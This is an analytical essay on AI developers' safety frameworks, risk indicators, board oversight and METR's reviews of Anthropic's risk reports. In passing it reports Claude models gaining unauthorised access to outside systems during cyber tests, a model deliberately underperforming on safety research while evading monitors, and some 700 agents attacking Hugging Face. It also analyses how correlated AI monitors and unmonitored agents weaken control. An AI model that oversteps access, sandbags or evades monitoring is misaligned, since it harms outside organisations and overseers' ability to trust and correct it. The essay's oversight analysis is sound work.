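*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on the framework by Campos and colleagues. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The table breaks down the results.

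| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs) fall under analysis and evaluation, where even the best practices score lowest. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without a defined risk tolerance, a capability threshold is as hard to justify as a refinery's leak limit based on its usual number of leaks. Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks.

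The governance scores matter most for what information reaches a board. Campos and colleagues want a central risk team to prepare the directors' information, and a chief risk officer who challenges managers but doesn't make the risky decisions. They also want internal auditors who report to a board committee. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit. Governance also has the widest gap between the median and the best existing practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that developers can borrow established governance methods from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

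These scores measure what developers have written down, so a developer may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present and did not judge its quality. They work at SaferAI, which created the framework they used as their standard. A developer with a different but sensible approach might score badly against it. The researchers publish a quotation and a reason for each score, so others can check their judgment.

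California's SB-53 gives large developers mixed incentives to be more specific. It requires them to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, which makes a precise promise more useful to the public but riskier for the company. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had already weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured their risk relative to competitors. If each developer accepts a little more risk because its rivals do, they can all lower their standards while still meeting their own rules.

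At least one framework has changed substantially since the assessment. The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that risks were acceptably low. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised that change, along with a separate compliance framework that he said placed no binding rules on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also list new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold is revised, directors need results under both versions, even if the new one is better, just as JPMorgan's directors did when the bank replaced its VaR model.

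### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks on a developer's risk reports come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) first reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions they might take on their own.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. But its own tests and other later evidence indicated that the model couldn't carry out research in important fields, so it agreed that the risk was very low. It also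 warned that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and asked Anthropic for evidence that would serve as a leading indicator.

Anthropic's August report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

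That doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the developer's tests give no false alarms. A clean result lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1% if the tests would detect a high risk 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would detect it 20% of the time. The other reason for reassurance, the models' limited abilities, also weakens as models become more capable.

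Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut their review but made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment for the assessment.

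METR measured progress with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table compares the estimated rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
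| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The evidence for a large acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact multiple.

The choice of models also affects the measured rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore learn about an acceleration late.

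The public can't check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could worsen the risk METR was studying. Removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial position. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that much of the case is missing. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let public officials see the evidence without publishing it.

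### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and considered that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

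The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. A reader could have believed that Anthropic was at 1.2 or at 1.97, which would require very different preparation. A coloured dashboard that shows a desk at 79% of its limit as green also hides how close the desk is to that limit.

Some outsiders had suspected a higher figure. In July, Kwa, a researcher at METR, used public information to argue that the speed-up plausibly exceeded a factor of two, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who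 works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, though she did not present this as METR's official finding.

Anthropic accepted part of that conclusion five days later. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. Acting on a forecast is sensible for a risk indicator because it gives the company more time to prepare. It also meant Anthropic didn't have to settle the disagreement about whether it had already crossed the threshold in July.

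By contrast, FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's published documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model marks both of its thresholds for AI research, one for automation and one for acceleration, as not reached. This doesn't necessarily mean that research has accelerated less at Google, because each developer writes its own thresholds. A regulator that added up the developers' red and green ratings would be combining ratings based on different criteria. BP's refineries had the same problem with overdue pipe inspections.

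### What can grow without any model crossing a threshold

Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a risk budget that a developer divides among different abilities. In principle, the budget limits the total risk, but their proposed register records the risk level of the developer's riskiest model. For example, a developer with a tolerance of 1% a year might run four models, each with an independent 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe that year. The register would show 0.4%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1.6%, which exceeds the tolerance.

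The same problem arises when a developer runs more copies of a single model. Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking a seriously harmful action on any task. If 1,000 agents each do 100 tasks a day, the developer should expect one such action about every 100 days. With 100,000 agents, it should expect about one a day. The model's test scores would be the same in both cases, so the capability threshold would give no warning.

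A test of one agent also won't reveal everything a large group of agents can do, including how it would divide up an attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Some coordinated with each other, while others came into conflict or duplicated work.

The share of a developer's research led by AI can also rise between tests. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A board could get an early warning from such a figure, because it changes as the company hands over work and doesn't depend on a model passing a new test. The estimate's weakness is that it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

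The share of work that AI does is also different from the speed-up it produces. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. A board might greatly overestimate the acceleration if it saw only the amount of code produced, or miss how little of the work people still did themselves if it saw only the speed-up.

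Developers also use AI models to monitor other AI models, so several safeguards may fail together. Suppose a developer has three monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 will get past all three. If all three run on the same model and miss the same actions, one in ten will. Each monitor's key control indicator (KCI) would show a 90% success rate in both cases.

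Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases, a shared dependence that a separate rating for each model wouldn't reveal.

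Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic discovered only while preparing records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

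Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Unknown incidents may also be harder to recognise than the ones Anthropic used to decide what to look for. Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, so it might share their blind spots. People or a different developer's model could check a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

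Using a different developer's model wouldn't remove the need for people. MINT Research reports that AI agents helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack repeatedly left out evidence and expressed too much confidence. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's monitors mostly missed a model's deliberately poor work.

A monitor's success rate also excludes any agents it doesn't cover. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. If monitors catch 99% of harmful actions by the agents they cover, but 5% of agents are unmonitored, the developer will catch only about 94% of harmful actions overall, assuming both groups take harmful actions at the same rate.

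The table pairs each of these kinds of growth with a figure that a developer's board could follow for the whole company.

| What grows | What a test of one model or monitor shows | What the board could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | How capable one agent is | Agents running each day, and how many can reach sensitive systems |
| AI's share of research | Whether a model can do selected tasks | Share of research that AI leads, and share of its results that people check |
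| Reliance on the same monitors | How often one monitor fails | Share of harmful test cases that every monitor misses, and share of agents that none watches |

Most of these figures would do well on two of the five tests for a KRI, because they can change before a loss and managers can combine them across teams. But none measures danger directly. A thousand agents that summarise documents may be less dangerous than one that can change the company's security settings, so the board would still need tests of individual models.

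METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It shows that an outside evaluator can examine internal AI use at several developers. But it covered only one month, and a board needs the same figures repeatedly to see whether reliance on agents is growing.

### Auditors and control standards

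Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

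The Accord addresses governance weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found. An internal team could collect risk figures from the whole company, and an auditor could check whether the safeguards behind those figures work. Common standards could also make developers' reports easier to compare. But the Accord covers only six companies and leaves out Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, three of the twelve in the assessment.

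Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so until then an auditor may have to judge a company's controls against the company's own rules. Having an auditor is also not enough by itself. American banks did not become less risky after the law forced them to create risk committees, and an auditor who checked each model separately could overlook the growing number of agents.

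An auditor's access and independence will therefore matter more than when the auditor is hired. METR could examine Anthropic's internal evidence because Anthropic allowed it to, and Anthropic decided which confidential details METR could publish. An auditor with guaranteed access could compare what the company's researchers knew with what its directors and the public were told. For Anthropic's August report, the auditor could check whether the directors read that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two or that it was just below two and might already be higher.
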